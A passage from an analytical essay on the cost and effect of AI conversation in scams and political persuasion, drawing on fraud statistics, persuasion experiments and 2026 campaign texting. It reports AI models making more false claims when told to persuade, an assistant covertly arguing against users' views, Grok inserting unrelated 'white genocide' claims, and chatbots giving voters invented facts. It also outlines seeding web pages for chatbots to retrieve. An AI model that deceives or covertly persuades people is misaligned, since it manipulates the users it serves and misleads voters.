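| Investment | 47,919 | 72,984 | +52% | $137,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance and confidence | 17,910 | 23,159 | +29% | $37,500 | $40,100 |
| Technical support | 36,002 | 47,794 | +33% | $40,700 | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 17,367 | 32,424 | +87% | $23,400 | $24,600 |
| Identity theft | 21,403 | 31,675 | +48% | $8,100 | $5,900 |
| Credit card and check fraud | 12,876 | 18,774 | +46% | $15,500 | $15,100 |

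Investment scams fit the prediction well, with many more complaints and a lower average loss. The other three conversational scams also grew, but their average losses rose. Identity theft and card fraud, which often involve no conversation, grew faster than romance and technical support scams, so something other than lower communication costs must have raised complaints in every category.

The FTC's data are also mixed. In 2024 the number of fraud reports was stable, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, which means there were roughly 40% more victims. Total losses grew by 25%, so the average victim lost about 11% less. That looks like what Herley's model predicts, and it happened in the year that LLMs became the main writing tool in the compounds. Since 2020, however, losses have grown largely because more people lost $100,000 or more, according to the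 FTC. Scammers who had only become less selective would mostly add smaller losses.

Other changes could explain much of the increase. Cryptocurrency lets scammers avoid banks, which might stop or refund a payment. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in reported losses in 2025, more than half of the FBI's total. Social media gave scammers new ways to find people. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) shows that reported losses to scams that began on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020.

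The timing is the best evidence that AI did not start the trend. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Losses then took another three years to double. The compounds had already built a profitable business with human labor before they had AI to write their messages. AI may have kept losses from leveling off, and it may have helped scammers reach victims in more languages, but national totals cannot separate these effects from other causes.

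Small changes in the share of victims who report fraud could also distort the figures. The FTC cites research finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. If that share rose by one percentage point, complaints would go up by about a fifth without any increase in fraud. Allowing for unreported cases, the FTC estimates that Americans may have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, more than 15 times what they reported.

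## Experiments on persuasion by AI conversation, 2024–2026

The effect of AI on political persuasion is easier to isolate than its effect on fraud, because researchers can randomly choose who talks to a chatbot. In a typical experiment, paid participants from a survey website state their opinion on an issue, exchange messages with a model instructed to change their mind, and state their opinion again. Researchers calculate the persuasion effect by comparing them with a control group that chats about something else or watches an unrelated video.

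A "point" can mean two things in these studies. Some measure how far the average answer moves on a scale from 0 to 100, and others measure the rise in the share of people who support a policy. Only the second resembles a conversion rate, and it can be much larger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which one conversation moved average opinion by about 12% of the scale's length but shifted support for a specific proposal by 21 percentage points, presumably because many people started near the line between support and opposition.

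### Does a conversation beat a single message?

The early evidence suggested that it did not. In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 argue against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on politics in the classroom (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). Some participants read a generic message, and others read a message tailored to their background and politics. A third group had a six-turn argument with the model, and a fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons to change.

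Argyle and colleagues expected the effects to rise in that order, but most of the treatments moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor dialogue clearly beat the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on opinion about immigration.

A much larger study found, by contrast, that conversations persuaded people more than a single written message did. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, using 707 political positions. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with it by 9.0. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 10.5.

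Conversation was therefore about 50% more persuasive than a single message. At the same ratio, dialogue would have added only 1.3 to 2 points in Argyle and colleagues' experiment, which could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 to 2 points, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. The 2024 conversations were also short, lasting a few minutes at most.

The studies' findings on tailoring are consistent. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party. On average this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, far too little for the earlier study to have detected. Tailoring seems to be one of the less important things a model can do to persuade people, though much of the alarm about AI persuasion concerns messages designed for individual voters.

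### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A model told to appeal to the listener's moral values moved it less than either. Across the eight approaches, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

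Training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one the second model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-weight models achieved without it. With this method, a version of Meta's Llama that can run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. A campaign or covert operator therefore doesn't need the largest model, or permission from the company that owns it.

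The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of all the models' claims accurate. But instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination.

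| | Average combination | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion effect, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Persuasion effect, people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.8 |

Persuasion rose by about 70%, while the number of false claims per conversation rose more than sevenfold. The false claims do not seem to have caused the increase in persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A plausible explanation for the rise in false claims is that a model asked for two dozen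 facts runs out of good ones. If so, an honest campaign might lose little persuasive power by checking its chatbot's claims, but a campaign that doesn't care about accuracy has no reason to pay for checking, because the harm from false beliefs falls on other people.

Instructions to supply facts may not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models a similar instruction and found no overall benefit. It appeared to help Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the model suggested an action, such as signing a petition, were associated with larger changes in opinion, but models may suggest actions mainly to people who already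 seem convinced.

### Candidates in three countries

People may change their view of a policy more readily than their vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of AI conversations on candidate preferences. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans had a short conversation with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved preferences by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate the model argued for.

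Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote, and ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

| Candidate the AI argued for | Increase in intended votes, compared with people whose AI argued for the rival |
|---|---|
| Harris (US) | 3.1 points |
| Trump (US) | 2.2 points |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 points |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 points |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 points |
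| Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 points |

These figures overstate what one side could gain because they combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. The American chatbots added 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump compared with people's answers before the conversation. The results also measure intentions rather than votes, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

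A related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs produced effects of more than 10 points. This suggests that AI is most persuasive on subjects people know little about, since Americans had already seen Trump run twice but few had thought much about psychedelics. If so, local contests and obscure ballot measures would be more vulnerable than presidential races, though four contests are too few to establish a pattern.

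Using facts also made the chatbot more persuasive in at least one case here. The chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised his intended vote by 7.2 points under normal instructions, but by only 2.5 when it had to avoid facts and evidence. The same restriction had no clear effect on voting intentions for the other Canadian candidate or in Poland. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

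More than half of the persuasive effect usually disappears within weeks. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on Americans' preferences remained after a month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A campaign that talks to voters a month before an election can therefore expect to keep only about two-fifths of the effect that an experiment measures on the day of the conversation.

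### From a tie with campaign adverts to a lead

In 2025, Chen and colleagues compared AI conversations with video adverts, which campaigns already buy. In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot called itself an AI or a person.

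The second experiment covered three issues with 5,267 participants and used real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again did no better than the adverts, and did slightly worse on one measure.

In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested four newer models on 12,988 people and found them more persuasive than adverts. On the immigration question, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for an advert. On the minimum wage, they shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because the advert failed to play, so the researchers took its effect from the earlier study and adjusted it to fit the new participants. The chatbots' effect was also larger than the unadjusted figure of 9.7 points.

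Another 6,157 people talked to a later set of models that November, in a round with no advert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8.

Better models probably explain part of the change, but the conversations had also grown longer. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words in August 2025, compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier experiments. Reading that much takes about two and a half minutes at 250 words a minute, not counting the time the person spends typing. The chatbots had one and a half times the advert's effect on opinions about immigration, but they used several times as much of people's attention. Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions only immediately afterward, so it is unclear whether the advantage lasts.

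*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters who included four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations can change what people do as well as what they think. Persuaders who switch to AI to save money therefore no longer have to accept less persuasive conversations.

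### What one changed mind costs

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much a campaign would have to pay per voter persuaded. They compared three ways of finding people to talk to a chatbot. First, they spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram adverts inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Second, they offered a $1 reward, spent $264.35 on adverts and gift cards, and got 102 conversations. Third, they priced the same conversation on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. With each method, computing cost about five cents per conversation.

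| Method | Getting a person to talk | Computing | Total per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | $3.63 | $0.05 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Adverts with a $1 reward | $2.59 | $0.05 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.34 | $0.05 | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that 5% of conversations produce a lasting change, the effect that remained after five weeks in the first experiment.

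If computing were free, each persuaded voter would cost $1 less, a saving of between 1% and 2%. Almost all of the possible saving on conversation has therefore already happened. Nearly all of the remaining cost is the price of attention, as in the invented example in the first section.

Even these prices are based partly on very brief exchanges. Only 73 of the 102 people who got the reward offer wrote a second message, and counting only those people raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73. In the survey experiments, by contrast, the typical participant wrote four messages.

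Chen and colleagues priced adverts at $50 per 1,000 views of an unskippable YouTube video, or five cents a view. They assumed that an advert in real life keeps only 1% of its laboratory effect, so a lasting effect of 5 points becomes 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views. That comes to $100 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper.

### The assumption behind the chatbot's advantage

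The 1% figure was the lowest estimate in a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals on how much of an advert's laboratory effect survives in real life. Estimates went as high as 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose 1% because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its laboratory effect, which they acknowledge may be too generous.

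The estimated cost per persuaded voter depends almost entirely on the share of the laboratory effect assumed to survive. If an advert costs five cents a view and has a laboratory effect of 5 percentage points, the cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by that share.

| Share of laboratory effect that survives | Adverts, per persuaded voter | Chatbots, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts 1%, chatbots 100% (original estimate) | $100 | $48–74 |
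| Adverts 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $341–526 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $4,780–7,360 |

Adverts become cheaper than every kind of chatbot recruitment once they keep a little more than 2% of their laboratory effect. If adverts and chatbots keep the same share, the comparison depends only on the price of exposure. A conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68 and an advert view costs five cents, so the chatbot is 48 to 74 times as expensive.

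Applying the same discount to adverts and chatbots is probably too harsh on chatbots. Part of the discount to an advert's persuasion effect allows for viewers who look away. People who type replies to a chatbot are paying attention, and the chatbot's acquisition cost already includes the people who ignored the invitation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the reward offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If 5% of those changed their minds, the offer persuaded about one in every 2,300 people who saw it, close to the one in 2,000 that Chen and colleagues assumed for YouTube.

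Other reasons for discounting the experimental results do apply to chatbots. In real life, people also hear from the other side. Paid survey-takers may also be unusually open to argument, and Chen and colleagues found them more engaged than people recruited through adverts. In Velez and colleagues' experiments, an openly persuasive chatbot moved paid survey-takers on Prolific by 0.56 to 0.82 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), while a similar conversation moved registered voters recruited by email by only 0.36. The settings were not identical, but the gap suggests that experiments on Prolific can overstate the effect by half or more.

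The realistic figure for chatbots is therefore between $48 and $526, and stronger models would not bring it down to $7. If the newer models' advantage on immigration lasted, the bottom of the range would fall to about $32. To match $7 at Prolific's prices, a conversation would need a lasting effect of more than 33 points. The best combination that Hackenburg and colleagues could construct produced a shift of 26 points on a scale among people who initially disagreed, measured the same day.

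The $7 figure is the weak point in this recalculation because it implies that one view of an advert changes the minds of 0.7% of viewers for at least a month. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, so 0.7 points from a single view looks high for a major election. The comparison depends on whether the lasting effect of one view is more than about 0.1 points, which is very hard to measure. Adverts could also be cheaper than Chen and colleagues assumed, since Google's prices were $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At those prices, adverts cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1% of their effect lasts.

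Adverts are also easier to buy in quantity. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which would gain 21,000 votes under the 1% assumption and 294,000 under the 14% assumption. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Even if all of them talked to the chatbot, the campaign would gain only 5,500 votes.

### When nobody has to talk about politics

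These estimates depend on forced exposure, which means showing a message to people who have agreed to receive it. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their findings, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, demanding political discussion with a machine. Campaigns that contacted voters in 2026 ran into this problem.

A company that runs a popular chatbot could tell it to insert political arguments into conversations that users had started for their own reasons, so it would not need to recruit anyone. Velez and colleagues tested this by building an AI assistant with web search, voice and an app. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get used to it, and the researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random. For eight weeks in August and September 2026, one group's assistant argued against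 each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some users in this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
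| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical number of words about the policy | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The covert arguments were rare, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and picked a policy that affects jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of users in the covert group had come across the policy. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The policy still came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Most other political subjects would have offered fewer chances to argue covertly. Abortion, for example, accounted for 0.04% of conversations on the platform.

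The rarity of the covert argument explains only part of the difference. Among people who received it, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings received the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views shifted no more. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills may be a weak form of persuasion.

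Timing also explains part of the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, while many covert remarks were weeks old when their effect was measured. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, about four times the covert effect. Consistent with this, the covert effect was larger among people whose conversation had included an opening for a covert remark in the day before the final survey.

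A small effect could still be worthwhile for the owner of a large platform, since the extra arguments cost almost nothing to deliver. One percentage point among ten million users would be 100,000 people. But the 95% range for that estimate runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction. Users outside an experiment would also have fewer reasons to keep talking.

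Unlike adverts, covert persuasion also made users slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they did not use it measurably less during the eight weeks. If a company argued harder or more often, more of its users would notice. People rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than an ordinary chat for "trying to persuade" them, compared with 0.13 for the covert version.

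## AI conversations in the 2026 US elections

Researchers can pay people to argue with a chatbot, but campaigns have to get voters to do it without paying them. In 2026 a growing number of American campaigns tried to start these conversations by text message. The case with the most public detail is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 7, in which the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, a former Democratic legislator, beat the conservative Maria Lazar.

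### One reply per 110 texts

Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group separate from Taylor's campaign, hired the startup Convos to text voters and have an AI assistant answer anyone who replied. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted voters it had identified as undecided. One text included an offer to discuss Taylor's record and the sentence "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions." According to Deseret News (2026), Convos had trained the assistant on Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and practical details about the election.

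More than 1.1 million people got a text, and over 10,000 of them, about 0.9%, replied in less than three weeks. That is about 300 times the rate at which Storm's pharmacy emails attracted visitors, but less than half the average response rate for advertising mail.

If every reply led to a conversation with the five-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues measured, the assistant won Taylor about 500 votes. Taylor received about 905,000 votes and Lazar 600,000, according to unofficial results in USA TODAY Network's *What was turnout in the Wisconsin Supreme Court election?* (2026). Switching 500 votes from Lazar to Taylor would account for 1,000 votes of the 305,000-vote margin. Even if all 1.1 million people had replied, the same effect would account for only 110,000.

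Five points may be too high, because some replies were probably insults or requests to stop, and the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiment had a smaller effect on preferences in the 2024 presidential race. It may also be too low, because voters knew much less about this race. Joe Bachman, a cofounder of Defend Our Courts, said most residents were still unsure whom to support less than two months before the election. But doubling either the effect or the number of replies gives only 1,000 switched votes, enough to decide only a very close election.

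### What a reply costs

The table shows the acquisition cost at Wisconsin's reply rate for a range of assumed prices. The lowest price comes from the earlier example of a SIM farm, which a lawful campaign could not use.

| Price per text | 1.1 million texts | Cost per reply | Cost per changed vote, before the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cents (SIM farm) | $2,200 | $0.22 | $4.40 |
| 1 cent | $11,000 | $1.10 | $22 |
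| 3 cents | $33,000 | $3.30 | $66 |
| 5 cents | $55,000 | $5.50 | $110 |

At three cents, a reply costs about as much as Chen and colleagues spent on adverts to get one person talking. Texting therefore doesn't seem to be a much cheaper way for lawful campaigns to get attention. A covert operator with a SIM farm could get replies for far less, if people replied as often and phone companies were slow to block the SIM cards.

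The assistant saved labor, but less than the size of the mailing suggests, because so few people replied that one office could have handled every conversation. If each of the 10,000 conversations had taken a person ten minutes, the work would have taken about 1,700 hours, or three weeks for 14 full-time staff. At $20 an hour, the staff would have cost about $33,000, the same as the texts at three cents each, so AI would have cut the total bill by roughly half.

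Text messages are also a poor fit for AI's strengths. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and elite debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to the length and speed of the debaters' replies, its effect fell by about 4 points and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. A campaign that keeps its texts short probably gives up much of the advantage AI showed in the laboratory.

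Long replies would be expensive to text, because phone companies generally charge by the segment of about 160 characters. A 294-word reply fills about a dozen segments. At three cents a segment, six such replies would cost about $2, roughly 40 times the five cents Chen and colleagues estimate for computing.

### AI texting in the midterms

Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). A competitor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Most campaigns still have a person write and send the first text, and the AI takes over when the recipient replies.

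Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said 5–10% of people respond, but the firm's totals work out to about one conversation per 100 texts. Both figures can be right if Vector counts only long exchanges as conversations. Santalucia also said 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. For 2.5 million texts, these percentages give between 12,500 and 50,000 long exchanges, a range that includes the firm's total. If so, many more people send a word or two than have a discussion in which they might change their minds.

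Most of the campaigns that bought these services are unknown. Vendors told Javaid that their clients did not want publicity, partly to keep their methods from rivals and partly because they did not know how voters would react. Republicans reportedly adopted AI faster than Democrats. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, discussed his use of it openly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lacked local consent. He used AI texting anyway because he wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening.

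Convos encourages its clients to say in the first text that it comes from an AI. Its cofounder Andrew Missey says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people are more willing to reply when they know this, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. Josh Justice, who runs a texting platform where people write the messages, told Javaid that a disclaimer would make AI texting much better ethically but would defeat its original purpose. Nathan Rifkin, whose firm works for progressive campaigns, worries that a chatbot speaking as the candidate could give false information or somebody could goad it into saying something horrific.

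Campaigns also use the conversations to learn what voters care about. An AI assistant can record thousands of questions and complaints a day, and a campaign can use these to choose its next message or whom to visit. A conversation can therefore be worth paying for even if it changes no votes. But people who answer texts from campaigns are a small and unusual group, so a campaign that treats them as typical voters could easily misjudge the public.

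Counts of texts and replies cannot show whether AI texting won votes, because they include no comparison group. Ordinary campaign texts, which researchers have studied more closely, raise turnout slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

Texting is also becoming a worse way for campaigns to reach voters. Apple has added features that can move campaign texts out of the main inbox, and one woman in Ohio told Javaid that she received up to five political messages a day. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit helps Democrats with digital marketing, says political texting worked until campaigns overused it, which is the crowding Anderson and de Palma described. Cheaper conversation could add to that crowding by giving campaigns another reason to send the first text.

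### How voters judge AI outreach

Missey's claim that people don't mind talking to an AI has some support from a larger experiment. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each person named an issue that mattered to them, read a randomly assigned description of a campaign that disagreed with them on it, and rated their reactions on seven-point scales. The campaign planned either to inform or to persuade people, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

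The table shows how much each feature changed the average answer. Asterisks mark differences small enough to be due to chance.

| Reaction | Persuasion instead of information, US / UK | AI instead of a human, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* / −0.23 | +0.02* / −0.03* |
| Feeling of a threat to one's freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
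| Expected positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

People disliked the AI on every measure except willingness to take part. On that measure, the results rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points in either country. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the AI than other people, perhaps because a machine is less awkward to disagree with.

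Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected AI to make an attempt at persuasion seem even worse, but found no sign of this. In Britain, the penalties for persuasion and for AI partly overlapped, so the total penalty for a persuasive chatbot was smaller than the two added together.

These answers concern an imagined encounter, and stated willingness is a poor guide to behavior. Average stated willingness was near the middle of the scale, at 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, but about 99% of the people texted in Wisconsin did not reply. The answers suggest that disclosure need not reduce the reply rate, but only a campaign that randomly varied its opening text could confirm that.

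The other penalties matter because they could apply to people who never reply. In Wisconsin, about 1.09 million people received a text and did not reply. If the text had lost Taylor one vote for every 2,200 of them, that would have canceled the 500 votes that the conversations might have won. The text also reminded them to vote, which could have helped her. Either effect could easily be larger than that of the conversations, and the number of replies does not measure either one.

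An organization that uses AI bears the loss of trust in itself, but part of the damage also falls on other campaigns, because someone who decides to avoid all future campaign contact stops listening to them too. This is another externality, and it gives each campaign too little reason to limit its use of AI.

### When voters start the conversation

When voters go to a chatbot with their own questions, the delivery costs and low reply rates discussed in the first section do not limit persuasion, because the voter has already chosen the subject and is waiting for an answer. To persuade these voters, a campaign has to influence what the chatbot tells them.

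Estimates of how much voters use chatbots for political questions vary widely. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report from October 2026, quotes Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship, who says about 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate while deciding how to vote. With roughly 240 million eligible voters, that would be about 60 million people. But a study for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, estimates only 650,000 political prompts a week. At that rate, it would take almost two years for 60 million people to send one prompt each. People may exaggerate their chatbot use in surveys, or the study may define political questions narrowly.

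Even the lower estimate is large compared with the response to campaign texts. If Wisconsin's share of those prompts matched its share of the population, its residents would ask nearly 12,000 political questions a week. The 1.1 million texts drew just over 10,000 replies in almost three weeks. But many of the 12,000 questions would be unrelated to the court race.

### Shaping the answers

Some attempts to influence chatbots only fill in missing facts. A Denver-area candidate for a regional transit board found that chatbots did not recognize the office as real, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). He discovered this using CampSight, a tool from the liberal group Run for Something that tracks what chatbots tell people about candidates. He then posted a profile on the election website Ballotpedia and got his opponents to do the same, so that the site would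 list the race.

The consulting firm Visigent planned a larger effort for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Its presentation, which Reuters obtained, proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots to find, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and material on Reddit and YouTube. The firm would check how the major chatbots answered political questions and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The Jerusalem Post does not report whether the campaign accepted the proposal. Fees for such work range from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands for work that includes consulting and advertising.

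Most of this expense is fixed, so the cost per voter depends on how many people ask. Suppose a campaign spends $20,000 a month for six months and a million voters ask about its race. The campaign pays 12 cents per voter, compared with $3.30 for a reply to a text. To match the text campaign's cost of $66 per changed vote, the altered answers would need to change only one vote in 550. If just 10,000 voters ask, the cost rises to $12 each, and the answers would need to change nearly one vote in five. Such paid campaigns therefore make more sense in large races, although a free Ballotpedia page may be enough in a small one.

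Competition could remove much of the benefit of a better campaign website. In the NOTUS study, chatbots answering questions about Georgia's Senate race repeatedly cited Democrat Jon Ossoff's website because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labeled, but his opponent could write better pages too. News coverage, which campaigns control much less, was still the most common source overall.

A covert operator can use the same method without revealing who wrote the pages, as Schroeder and colleagues predicted. Attracting human readers has been one of the main difficulties for influence operations, but a planted page only has to be among the pages a chatbot retrieves. Obscure subjects are probably the most vulnerable, because there are fewer reliable pages to compete with the planted one.

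### The quality of chatbots' voting advice

Chatbots recommended candidates in some tests but not in others. In the NOTUS study, chatbots refused to endorse anyone or predict a winner. On the day before the midterms, McQue reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026).

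The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. A chatbot that refuses to say which candidate is better may still name one when voters describe their views and ask for the closest match. Matt Lusty, a political consultant in Utah, told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom he should support as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended a candidate on the false grounds that Donald Trump had endorsed that person. In a Scottish case described by Marketplace, a chatbot invented a candidate and gave a voter the wrong district.

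Such errors could mislead individual voters without helping either side overall. A chatbot can change a result only if its answers favor one side. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot designed to be neutral, which drew on California's official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures. Voters who used it answered detailed questions better than those who used an ordinary digital guide, but it had no clear effect on how they said they voted or whether they voted at all.

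A smaller test by Velez and colleagues suggests how much a slanted answer might change opinion. Before their main experiment on basic income, they paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which took a favorable view with some users and a balanced one with others. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income, and 0.10 of that shift remained three weeks later. The two experiments covered different subjects, but the comparison suggests that an assistant has much more influence when the conversation is already about the issue, as it is when a voter asks about a candidate.

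A campaign would probably achieve less than this, because it can supply sources but cannot give the chatbot instructions. The company that runs the chatbot can do both. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to notice because nobody had asked about South Africa, but a slanted answer to a voter's question about a candidate would be much harder to spot.

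## Which past countermeasures would work against AI persuasion

Each countermeasure that worked against spam, robocalls or scams relied on a signal that senders could hardly avoid giving. Spammers had to send nearly the same offer to millions of people, and scammers had to collect money somehow. Whether an old countermeasure will work against AI persuasion depends largely on whether senders still give the signal it relied on.

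| Countermeasure | Signal it relied on | In fraud by AI conversation | In political persuasion by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | The same words or offer in many messages | Weak until the scammer mentions money | Weak, because the "offer" is a lawful opinion |
| Limits on sending | One sender contacting many strangers | Present | Present, unless the voter starts the conversation |
| Sender authentication | A forged name, number or domain | Present only in impersonation | Present only in impersonation |
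| SIM and account rules | Many accounts run by few people | Present | Present in covert networks only |
| Pressure on payments | Money moving from victim to sender | Present | Absent, though clients still pay vendors |
| Liability rules | A loss in pounds or dollars | Present | Absent |

Fraud that uses AI still has most of fraud's old weak points because it still ends in a payment. A campaign that texts voters under its own name gives defenders hardly anything to detect except the large number of strangers it contacts.

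### When every conversation differs

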